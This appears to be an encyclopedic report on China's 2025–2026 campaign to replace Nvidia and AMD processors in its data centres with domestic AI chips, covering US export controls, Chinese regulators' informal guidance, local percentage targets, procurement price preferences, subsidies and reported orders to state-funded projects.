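# China's push for domestic AI chips in data centres, 2025–2026

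## AI chips, US export controls and how Beijing steers buyers

China's push for domestic AI chips is a government effort to move the country's data centres from processors designed by the US companies Nvidia and AMD to ones designed by Chinese companies. The government uses published targets, subsidies, unpublished instructions to buyers and import controls, and the push intensified in 2025. It is part of a wider aim that dates back to at least 2014, when the Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy with the goal of a world-leading industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That aim became more urgent when the US government began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Both governments have since restricted Chinese purchases from Nvidia, sometimes in the same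 month, and it is often hard to tell whose restriction made a company buy less.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training and running AI models. This work mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Market researchers count AI chips by the card, regardless of each card's computing power.

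Training builds a model from data. The chips take in a batch of text, compute the model's predictions, measure the error and slightly adjust billions of numerical parameters to reduce it, then repeat this for weeks or months. A large model needs thousands of chips working together. They must exchange results after every step, so slow links between them can slow down training even when the chips are fast.

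Inference means running a trained model for users. A language model generates its answer one word fragment at a time, and the chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each fragment. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, often limits speed more than the chip's arithmetic speed does. A few chips can serve one copy of a model, so an operator can introduce weaker or unfamiliar chips gradually.

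Nvidia cut down several chips for China to stay within US rules, and the cuts affected training and inference differently. The A800 is an A100 with the speed of the link between chips lowered from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which hurts large training jobs most. The H800 had the same limit of 400, but the Chinese company DeepSeek still used it for its language model. The later H20, derived from the H100, has fewer computing cores but keeps fast memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for inference.

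A buyer that leaves Nvidia gives up software as well as hardware. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with its own chips, and over nearly two decades developers have built many libraries, debugging tools and hand-tuned routines around it. Most developers write in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which can in principle run on other chips, but the underlying routines that take up most of the computing time are often specific to CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to replace them with routines for Huawei's platform, CANN, check that the model still gives the same results, and then tune it until it runs fast enough. This work adds a cost that is not included in the chip's price. The cost is higher for training, where one fault can spoil weeks of work on thousands of chips, than for inference, where engineers can move one finished model at a time. A buyer with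 a large stock of Nvidia chips may therefore prefer another Nvidia chip to a domestic one with a higher rated speed.

### Suppliers and buyers

Eight Chinese suppliers matter most here:

- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs the Ascend family, the best-selling domestic line. The US lawyer Peter Lichtenbaum, in a client briefing on chip controls (Lichtenbaum (2025)), called it the primary designer of powerful chips in China.
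- T-Head is the chip unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company.
- Kunlunxin is the chip subsidiary of Baidu, the search company.
- Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- Hygon sells server processors based on technology that AMD contributed to a joint venture in 2016, and AI chips alongside them.
- MetaX, a Shanghai company that former AMD staff founded in 2020, designs graphics processors for AI work.
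- Moore Threads, which a former head of Nvidia's China business founded in Beijing the same year, designs chips for both graphics and AI.
- Enflame, also in Shanghai, has the games and messaging company Tencent as a major shareholder.

A chip counts as domestic if a Chinese company designed it, even if parts of it come from abroad. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei used other design firms as go-betweens to get Ascend chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Washington has restricted since December 2024. Buyers can follow an order to buy domestic chips only as far as the chips' supply and performance allow.

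The government has different leverage over each of the three main kinds of buyer. State-funded data centres, meaning any project with some government money, depend on officials for funds and approvals, and officials can make either conditional on the choice of chip. Many of these projects are officially called "intelligent computing centres", and local governments often pay part of the cost. Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) cited government procurement documents showing that investment in computing data centres rose ninefold in 2024, to 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion).

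The central government owns China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, telecoms companies that also run large cloud businesses. They buy much of their equipment through tenders, which leave records of the purchases. Private cloud and internet companies, chiefly Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Baidu, spend their own money and disclose much less about what they buy. Alibaba and Baidu also own chip designers, so when either installs a domestic chip, it may be obeying an official or giving work to its own subsidiary.

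### US export controls since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, so its rules are the first limit on what Chinese companies can order from Nvidia. Nvidia has responded to new limits by designing chips that fall just below them, and BIS has then extended its controls to those chips. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's 2025 report and its *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Those for the latest rule come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

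| Date | US measure | Share Washington demanded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100 | None |
| October 2023 | Wider limits that also catch the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China | None |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | None |
| July 2025 | Reversal: Washington agrees to let H20 sales resume | 15% of sales revenue, under terms reported in August |
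| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 | 25%, collected as an import tariff |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for AI chips going to data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China | None |

The April 2025 requirement worked as a ban while it lasted. Nvidia (2025) told investors that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and that the US government had said on 14 April that the rule would stay in force indefinitely. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Chinese companies that bought no new H20s from Nvidia over the next three months may simply have been unable to get them, so the lack of purchases is poor evidence of pressure from Beijing.

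American officials disagreed about the reversal. Bloomberg (2025) reported that supporters wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on less advanced American technology, which would deprive Huawei of revenue and the know-how that comes from a broad customer base. Opponents in the administration thought renewed sales would strengthen China's technology companies.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go on to China. The US government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. American law forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff avoids either prohibition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026),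 the rule that put the decision into effect, also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. By late February 2026, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in data centres in third countries, which they could do without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

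Washington has also made domestic chips legally risky to use. In May 2025 BIS judged that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US export controls and warned that using them could also violate those controls. According to Lichtenbaum, the prohibition BIS invoked also covers buying, financing, storing and transporting such goods. Following Beijing's preference for domestic chips can therefore expose a Chinese company with business abroad to American penalties.

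### Which Chinese body can do what

Five Chinese bodies influence chip purchases, each at a different stage. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, approves large investment projects and directs state investment, so it has most influence before a data centre is built. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecoms and data-centre operators and runs policy for the chip industry. The customs administration can inspect, delay or turn back shipments at the border, and is the only one of the five that can stop a foreign chip without the buyer's cooperation.

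China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, has direct leverage over Nvidia through the conditions it set when it approved the company's purchase of the networking firm Mellanox in 2020. One condition requires Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this may have helped them stockpile before new US controls took effect. Such conditions can leave a company required by Chinese law to keep supplying China and required by US law to stop. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the conditions, and continued its investigation.

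The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, holds the most direct published power over what buyers may install. Operators of "critical information infrastructure", which includes telecoms, transport and finance but has no clear limits, must get clearance from its review office before they buy network products that might affect national security. DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, found the system deliberately vague, since the office can apparently also open reviews on its own initiative, on grounds the rules do not specify. One risk the rules do list is an interruption of supply for political, diplomatic or trade reasons. US export controls create that risk, so the CAC can object to an American chip without finding a flaw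 in it.

### How guidance works

Much of the pressure on buyers has come from outside these formal procedures. Chinese officials often steer companies through guidance, which consists of unpublished instructions given in a notice, a meeting or a phone call. The public learns of it, if at all, from people who speak to reporters anonymously. In a typical account, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), sources said that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks that summer, discouraging use of the H20. The notices were firmest about government and national security work, whether done by state enterprises or private companies.

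Some of these instructions discourage purchases without forbidding them. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes official encouragement to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary", which leaves room for a company that can justify its need. In September 2025 the CAC reportedly went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Export Compliance Daily (2025).

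The reasons officials leave guidance unpublished can only be inferred. They can withdraw a quiet instruction without embarrassment if domestic chips run short, and they can ask more of some companies than of others. A published ban on American chips would also invite a complaint under world trade rules and give Washington a reason to retaliate. Dan Kim, a former US Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily that Beijing wants strong AI, for which the best chips are American, but also wants to avoid depending on those chips. He was unsure how serious Beijing was about the September ban. Guidance suits these competing aims because officials can tighten or relax it from one month to the next.

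The legal force of Beijing's notices about Nvidia chips is unclear, because companies have no public text to interpret or contest in court. Companies still have good reason to treat the notices as binding, because regulators can find a legal basis for action later. In 2021 regulators reportedly warned the ride-hailing company DiDi to delay its share listing in New York. DiDi went ahead, and two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a cybersecurity review, although the rules then in force gave no clear grounds for one. DigiChina points out that the government made foreign listings a ground for review only after it had begun reviewing DiDi. A year after announcing the review, the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The fine was formally for breaches of data and security laws, so the case does not prove that DiDi was punished for ignoring the warning.

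Guidance also leaves a gap in the public record. In October 2025, a month after the reported order on the RTX Pro 6000D, Reuters wrote that Chinese accusations of security risks in Nvidia and Intel chips had led to no regulatory action, which was correct if only published decisions are counted.

### The Micron restriction of 2023

The CAC had used its formal powers against an American chip company once before. On 31 March 2023 it announced a review of products sold in China by the memory-chip maker Micron. Seven weeks later it declared that they had failed and barred operators of critical information infrastructure from buying them. It did not name the risks it had found or the products concerned, Reuters reported in *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected very little effect, because Micron's main customers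 in China made phones and computers and few of its chips went into servers there.

They were right about Micron as a whole, which still earned $3.4 billion in mainland China, 12% of its revenue, in its 2025 business year. In October 2025, however, two people with knowledge of the decision told Reuters that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because sales had never recovered from the ban. It would keep selling to carmakers, phone makers and two Chinese customers with large data centres abroad, one of them the computer maker Lenovo.

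The ban formally covered only part of the market, yet Micron gave up on nearly all of its data-centre business in China. Buyers the ban did not cover may also have avoided Micron, either because they could not tell whether they counted as critical infrastructure or because they took the decision as a sign of what officials wanted. Reuters' account is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, since it does not break down the lost sales by customer.

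Micron was also easy to replace. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea sell comparable memory and gained from its absence, as did the Chinese makers YMTC and CXMT. A data centre can also switch memory suppliers without rewriting its software. A buyer told to give up Nvidia has no foreign substitute outside the reach of US controls and has years of CUDA code to convert, so it has far more reason to delay or ask for an exception.

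## Published targets, purchasing preferences and subsidies

China's published documents on AI chips are milder than the Micron decision, which barred some customers from buying a named company's products. They set goals for the share of domestic chips in data centres, favour Chinese-made goods in government purchasing and subsidise computing costs. The national documents are vague about chips, and most numerical targets come from cities and provinces.

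### National plans

Six national bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* in October 2023 (full translation by CSET, Georgetown University, 2023). They included MIIT, the CAC and the commission that supervises the central government's companies, among them the three telecoms operators. The plan's main goal was 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion calculations per second) of computing capacity by 2025, 35% of it for AI. An appendix gives yearly values for eight indicators, including total capacity, network delay and the number of intelligent computing centres, which was to reach 50. None of the indicators covers the share of domestic chips.

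The plan does mention domestic hardware, but in softer terms. On supply-chain security, the six bodies call for "independently controllable" solutions, a common official phrase for technology that a foreign government cannot cut off. They encourage builders to use "secure and trustworthy basic software and hardware". They are more direct about storage, promoting domestically produced key components. For graphics processors, they ask only for pilot projects and model products. None of this obliges data centres to buy domestic hardware. However, the plan also urges local governments to write their own concrete plans, and several of those contain percentages.

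In 2025, MIIT invited companies and institutes to apply for subsidies and other help in developing 22 data-centre technologies by 2026 (*Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign*, CSET translation, 2025). This support may improve what domestic suppliers can offer, but it gives buyers no direct reason to choose them.

The ministry's June 2026 guidelines on AI and telecoms set goals up to 2030. *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives numerical goals for networks and applications. For example, city computing networks with a one-millisecond delay should cover more than 75% of their intended area by 2028. The article's only remark about domestic hardware comes from an outside researcher, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expected better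 infrastructure to help China's own software and hardware makers. The article does not include the reported national target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, about 33 times the 2025 goal. That target is for total capacity and does not specify whose chips should supply it.

### Shanghai's 50% target and similar ones elsewhere

Shanghai's best-known target was for domestic chips to make up more than 50% of the computing chips in newly built intelligent computing centres by 2025, and for domestic products to make up more than 50% of the storage. Existing centres could keep the chips they had. A brokerage note, *"Computing Power Pujiang" Plan Drives Computing Power Ahead* (2024), dates the plan to 22 March 2024 and quotes its wording, which matches the English summary by the market information company SMM (2024). Some accounts place the target in 2023. That date may come from a different Shanghai plan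 of October 2023, which Global Times described as aiming for independent, large-scale computing systems able to train very large models.

Other local governments published targets within months. Guangdong, the southern province where Huawei and Tencent have their headquarters, wanted 70% of newly added computing power to be domestic by the end of 2025, according to China Electronics News' *Guangdong Issues Action Plan for High-Quality Development of Computing Infrastructure* (2024). The city of Tianjin's July 2024 plan, which the technology news site Laoyaoba reprinted, went further in one respect because it covers chips in all the city's computing centres, including old ones. Shenzhen set a general goal of making its computing infrastructure markedly more self-controllable but gave no percentage.

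In its April 2024 plan, the city of Beijing aimed to be able, by 2027, to build intelligent computing centres that are 100% self-controllable. *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions*, a summary by the consultancy China Policy, describes this as a target of 100% domestic AI infrastructure. But a city can meet the plan's goal, which concerns only the ability to build such centres, while most of its data centres still run on Nvidia chips.

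Shanghai raised its target a year after setting the first one. The Shanghai economy and informatisation commission's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Intelligent Computing Cloud Industry* (2025) set a goal of 200 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2027, with more than 70% of it self-controllable.

| Government and date | Target | What it counts | Where it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
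| Shanghai, March 2024 | Over 50% domestic | Chips | Newly built intelligent computing centres | 2025 |
| Guangdong, March 2024 | 70% domestic | Computing power | New capacity | End of 2025 |
| Beijing, April 2024 | 100% self-controllable | Ability to build such centres | City | 2027 |
| Tianjin, July 2024 | Over 60% domestic | Chips | All the city's computing centres | 2026 |
| Shanghai, March 2025 | Over 70% self-controllable | Computing power | All the city's AI computing | 2027 |

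The percentages are not comparable, because some count chips and others count computing power. Suppose a data centre has 600 domestic chips and 400 foreign ones that are each three times as fast. Domestic chips make up 60% of the total, enough to match Tianjin's threshold. But they supply 600 of the 1,800 units of computing power, or 33%, less than half of what Guangdong asked for. A target for the number of chips is easier to meet with many weak ones. The Shanghai commission does not define "self-controllable" and could apply it to more or fewer chips than "domestic" would cover.

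Shanghai's later target is also much harder to meet because it covers the whole city rather than only new centres. In January 2026 an official of the commission said the city had reached 120,000 petaFLOPS, or 120 exaFLOPS, of AI computing, China Daily reported. That exceeded the target of 100 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025 given in Huanqiu's *Shanghai to Build a World-Class AI Industry Ecosystem by End of 2025* (2025). The 2027 target is for 140 of 200 exaFLOPS to be self-controllable. Even if all of the next 80 exaFLOPS qualified and the city retired nothing, 60 of the 120 exaFLOPS it had in January 2026, or half, would also have to qualify. The 120 exaFLOPS total is not split by origin, so it does not show whether Shanghai was on course for 2027 or had met its 2025 target for self-controllable computing.

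### The price preference in government purchasing

The clearest rule favouring domestic goods covers all kinds of products. A September 2025 notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, gives domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing from 1 January 2026 (State Council General Office, 2025). The notice and the instructions for applying it are public.

Whether a product counts as domestic here depends on where it is made, not on the designer's nationality. Under the definition summarised by China Daily (2025), a company must manufacture the product in China, and components made in China must account for a set share of its component costs. For some products, key components or production steps must also be Chinese. Assembly must turn the parts into a new product with a new name, according to *China to Grant 20% Price Edge for Domestic Goods in Government Procurement*,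 a briefing from SESEC, a European standards office in China.

These criteria fit AI chips awkwardly. The State Council's accounting rules normally apply two levels down, to the parts of a product's parts. In a server, that could mean assessing the chip and memory on an accelerator board rather than the board itself. A chip that Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan might then count against a server's domestic share, although the industry calls it a domestic chip. Foreign ownership, however, does not disqualify a product. The Finance Ministry's *Opinions on Implementing the Notice on Domestic Product Standards in Government Procurement* (2025), which MIIT also signed, require equal treatment for qualifying products from foreign-invested companies. They also instruct officials to act against buyers that specify brands or discriminate by an investor's nationality.

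Under the Shanghai finance bureau's *Notice on Implementing Domestic Product Standards and Policies in Government Procurement* (2026), when domestic and non-domestic products compete, evaluators take 20% off the price of the domestic bid before comparing it with the others. If a bid contains several products, the whole bid gets the deduction when those that qualify as domestic make up at least 80% of the total product cost.

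For example, a public university that wants a cluster for a fixed amount of AI work might receive two bids that meet its technical requirements, one for foreign hardware at 100 million yuan and one for qualifying domestic hardware at 120 million. If the university decides on price alone, the domestic bid wins, because evaluators deduct 20% from its price and treat it as 96 million. A domestic bid wins on these terms if it is less than 25% more expensive than the foreign one, since 125 × 0.8 = 100. The deduction applies only to scoring, so the university still pays the full 120 million.

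The 80% rule can reverse that result. If imported networking equipment makes up a quarter of the domestic bidder's product costs, only 75% of those costs count as domestic and the bid gets no deduction. The evaluators then compare the domestic bid of 120 million with the foreign bid of 100 million, and the foreign bid wins. The preference matters less where quality also earns points, because it changes only the price score.

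The purchasing preference applies only to buyers covered by Chinese procurement law, which are government bodies and public institutions that spend budget money, such as ministries, universities and public hospitals. Alibaba and ByteDance can ignore it when they buy for themselves, and the state-owned telecoms companies hold tenders under separate rules.

### Lists of approved chips

State buyers also work from lists of approved technology under Xinchuang, a programme that promotes domestic products in public-sector IT. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that MIIT had added AI chips to an official procurement list for the first time, with processors from Huawei and Cambricon. Several other reports, including TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List* and Agarwal's *China turns to domestic AI chips*, rely on the Financial Times and do not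 independently confirm its account. According to Tom's Hardware's *China starts list of government-approved AI hardware suppliers*, the list was to go to ministries, state-owned companies and public institutions, so it would reach state companies that the 20% preference does not cover.

On 26 May 2026, two state security-testing centres published evaluation results that listed nine AI chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). The nine include Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, two chips from Alibaba's T-Head, and products from Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* notes that neither Cambricon nor Baidu's Kunlunxin is on the list.

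Cambricon's absence is hard to reconcile with the December report. The ministry and the testing centres may keep separate lists, or the earlier approval may have been provisional. The May announcement is still much better evidence that an approved list exists. Approval makes a chip an easy choice for a cautious state buyer, who can point to the list if anyone questions the purchase. It does not show that buyers must choose from the list or have placed any orders.

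### Energy rules and electricity prices

Energy rules could discourage the use of Nvidia's H20 chip without naming it. In July 2024 the Chinese government published a plan to cut data centres' energy use and carbon emissions. The plan tightens the energy review of new projects and requires new or expanded data centres to use servers that meet two named efficiency standards. A developer that proposes servers below these standards risks failing the review before construction starts.

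The H20 may score poorly if officials measure calculations per watt, because its computing power has been reduced. But the plan refers to standards for servers in general and does not name the H20, so whether it excludes the chip depends on how reviewers treat servers built around AI chips. Using the rules to exclude the H20 has been reported, but the published wording does not settle whether they do. Domestic chips have to meet the same standards and could also fail them.

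Evidence for electricity discounts for data centres that use domestic chips likewise comes from press reports. The support described in published documents is broader. Shanghai's commission promises intelligent computing centres a secure power supply, encourages them to save money by using more power at cheaper times of day, and gives important centres priority in energy quotas, all without any condition about chips. Beijing penalises waste by charging higher electricity prices to data centres that exceed energy standards, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm.

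### Computing vouchers and building subsidies

Computing vouchers subsidise companies that rent AI computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025, in its economy and informatisation commission's *Measures to Further Expand the Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The city pays up to 30% of a company's rental costs. For young, small firms, the city and district together can pay up to 100% for a year. If every recipient got 30%, the fund would support 2 billion yuan of rentals.

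The voucher terms do not require domestic chips, so a start-up could in principle use a voucher to rent Nvidia hardware. However, under the city's March 2025 document, subsidies go to users of cloud services that have joined the city's computing platform, and officials could favour providers with domestic chips when deciding which to admit.

Shanghai reserves a separate subsidy for domestic technology, which pays projects up to 10% of the cost of building "self-reliant" computing facilities. Beijing's 2024 plan promises to refund part of the investment of companies that buy self-controllable graphics processors, though a brokerage summary of the plan gives no rate. These subsidies are tied much more directly to the choice of chip than vouchers are.

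Reports of Beijing's spending on computing subsidies since 2023 differ by a factor of ten. China Daily (2026) put the total at over 700 million yuan (about $100 million) and CGTN put it at more than 7 billion yuan (around $1 billion), although both were covering the same official's remarks. A translation error would explain the gap, because Chinese counts large sums in units of 100 million, which translators sometimes mistake for billions. The lower figure is also closer in scale to Shanghai's voucher fund. CGTN also reported that the money had helped nearly 100 companies cut their computing costs by more than 15%, but neither report links the subsidies to domestic chips.

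### How subsidies change the cost of a cluster

The 20% scoring advantage does not apply to a private company's purchases, so its choice depends on what it actually pays. Suppose it compares the same two clusters as the university, and both do the same amount of work. The foreign one costs 100 million yuan and draws 1 megawatt, including cooling. The domestic one costs 120 million yuan and draws 1.5 megawatts, because it needs more chips. Both run continuously for four years, and electricity costs 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour. These numbers are illustrative, as is the 50% electricity discount for domestic chips.

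The foreign cluster uses 1,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 5.3 million yuan a year, or 21 million over four years. The domestic cluster's bill is 50% higher.

| Cost over four years, million yuan | Foreign cluster | Domestic cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 100.0 | 120.0 |
| Electricity at the normal price | 21.0 | 31.5 |
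| Total without subsidies | 121.0 | 151.5 |
| Total with half-price electricity for domestic chips | 121.0 | 135.8 |
| Total with half-price electricity and a 10% building subsidy | 121.0 | 123.8 |

The power discount alone closes about half of the gap. With a building subsidy at Shanghai's maximum rate, here applied to the hardware price, the difference falls below 3 million yuan. The table leaves out the cost of moving software from CUDA, which could still lead a buyer to choose the foreign cluster. If the domestic cluster needed twice as much electricity as the foreign one, halving its electricity price would only make the two electricity bills equal.

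Subsidies of this size may not be enough on their own for a company with a lot of CUDA code to switch to domestic chips. They would matter more to a new data centre with little software to convert, or to a company that already expects officials to object to Nvidia chips.

### Public statements about foreign chips

China's foreign ministry usually criticises Washington when journalists ask about American chips. In November 2026 a reporter asked spokesperson Mao Ning about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite US controls. Mao said she did not know about the case and that China's position was consistent. She objected to the US "overstretching" national security and suppressing Chinese institutions (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026).

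Mao presented Chinese buyers as victims of American restrictions and did not mention China's own. The case is awkward for both governments, because the university is a public institution under MIIT, the ministry that reportedly put domestic AI chips on the state's purchasing list. Mao did not say that the university should have bought Chinese chips. This is consistent with there being no published ban, but it is weak evidence about unpublished instructions, because a foreign ministry spokesperson would have little reason to reveal them.

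Economic officials also publicly welcome foreign companies. Shanghai's March 2025 document, which sets the 70% target, invites overseas cloud providers to set up in the city and supports Chinese cloud companies that want to build computing capacity abroad.

### Enforcement and the question of a ban

The local targets come with little visible enforcement. In the Shanghai and Tianjin documents, each task has a responsible department, but the percentage for domestic chips is listed among the general goals, with no department attached and no penalty for missing it. The price preference has stronger enforcement provisions. Losing bidders can complain, and a supplier whose claim to be domestic is challenged must produce accounts, contracts and purchase records or lose the advantage. The Finance Ministry also tells local officials to hold buyers responsible for failing to apply the preference.

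In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a nationwide survey of computing facilities. Shanghai's notice to companies, from the city's economy and informatisation commission (2025), covers data centres that are running, under construction or planned. Operators had to report how many chips each data centre had and what share was domestic as of 31 March 2025, about two weeks before Washington halted H20 sales. Under the notice, companies are answerable for the accuracy of their figures and may not leak or sell the data. Officials could therefore compare each operator's domestic share with the local target, which outsiders cannot do.

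None of these documents bans foreign AI chips. Targets of 50%, 60% or 70% leave room for them, and the purchasing rules are written on the assumption that foreign products will compete. An unpublished order could still be much stricter. The press has reported a nationwide 50% quota and a November 2025 order to state-funded data centres, both of which go beyond the published texts.

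## Reported orders to state-funded data centres

### The nationwide 50% quota

In August 2025 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Shanghai's target of more than 50% domestic chips had become compulsory nationwide. The claim came from one unnamed adviser in the data-centre industry, according to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than*.

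Accounts of the SCMP story differ on who had to comply. PC Gamer describes a rule for data-centre operators in general, while Zafar, in *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip*, limits it to publicly funded or state-run centres. The narrower version is more plausible, because officials have more leverage over projects that depend on state money.

It is also unclear whether the quota covered older centres. Shanghai's target applied only to newly built ones, but the wording PC Gamer quotes does not include that limit. If older centres were covered, one already running 1,000 Nvidia cards would need more than 1,000 domestic cards to get above 50%, unless it removed some of the Nvidia cards.

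An industry adviser may well know what officials are asking of data centres, but could also mistake similar local targets for a national rule. By mid-2025 Shanghai, Guangdong and Tianjin had all published targets of 50% or more, and an adviser with clients in all three might reasonably conclude that the policy was national. In *Tech war*, Pan (2024) had already reported for the SCMP that data centres built by governments often had to use domestic hardware. No known national document contains the quota. The SCMP story is therefore fair evidence that pressure had spread beyond Shanghai, but weak evidence of a single national rule.

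The newspaper's sources also described practical problems with mixing chips. They considered Chinese chips usable for inference but still preferred Nvidia's for training, and they said operators were struggling to make models developed on Nvidia's CUDA software work with Huawei's CANN. An operator could avoid some of these problems by keeping the two kinds of chip in separate clusters and using the Chinese chips for inference, but a centre built mainly for training would be less able to do so.

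### The November 2025 order

On 5 November 2025 Reuters reported a much stricter rule, in an article that ran in full as The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the government had issued guidance on new data-centre projects. Any project that had received state money, however little, was to use only domestic AI chips. As the two sources described it, the rule works like this:

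1. If a project has received no state money, the order does not apply.
2. If it has received state money and is less than 30% complete, the developer must remove any foreign AI chips already installed, or cancel plans to buy them.
3. If it has received state money and is further along, officials decide case by case.

Reuters did not report how officials measure completion. The figure for a single site could differ depending on whether they count the budget spent, the construction finished or the chips installed. Developers generally install chips late, once the building has power and cooling, so a project less than 30% complete would more often have to cancel chip orders than remove installed chips. The reported rule concerns new projects and does not mention finished data centres, so if officials applied it as described, most Nvidia chips already running in China stayed in place.

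The order covered Nvidia's H20 and two more powerful chips, the H200 and B200. US rules barred the H200 and B200 from China at the time, but Reuters reported that they were widely available there through grey-market sellers. Officials may have wanted to stop state money from paying for smuggled chips, or to keep the chips out of state-funded projects even if the US lifted its ban. A month later the US decided to allow the H200 into China, but new state-funded projects could not use it if the order was still in force.

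Some projects stopped before construction began. One of the two sources said a private technology company that had received state funding put a planned facility in a north-western province on hold. The company had intended to use Nvidia chips there. The case shows that the phrase "any state funds" can cover projects run by private companies.

Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data-centre projects in China had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Most data centres in the country had received some state help with construction. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *How China's AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* that only a small group of private companies that build their own data centres would be exempt from the reported rule.

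However, the $100 billion is a poor measure of the business that foreign chipmakers stood to lose. It covers several years of past spending, including spending on things other than chips, and much of the money went to projects the order may not have affected. A month earlier, Reuters had put 2024 investment in computing data centres at only $3.4 billion. The two totals are so far apart that they must count different things, but Reuters did not explain the difference. Reuters also said it was unclear how many projects the order covered.

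### The NDRC's draft plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and the aim was to connect the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Local suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of "technology such as AI chips". The report, which The Edge Singapore carried as *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, attributed all this to people familiar with the matter, who also said that discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

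Most of the money would come from government debt, including special bonds that usually run for more than ten years, and from state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement these sources. The total excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent on their own data centres. Linking the network with the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

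The 80% share would reserve a large market for Chinese suppliers. If, for illustration, half of the 2 trillion yuan were spent on the technology the share covers, domestic suppliers would receive at least 800 billion yuan over five years, or an average of 160 billion a year.

The overall sum was old news, according to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026). In January 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration issued guidelines on data infrastructure, and officials at the launch projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. That projection supports Bloomberg's total but not the 80% share, for which the only evidence is Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Some later coverage was less cautious. In July Fortune (2026) wrote that China was allocating the money and that domestic companies "will" supply at least 80% of core technologies,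 though it cited only the earlier Bloomberg report.

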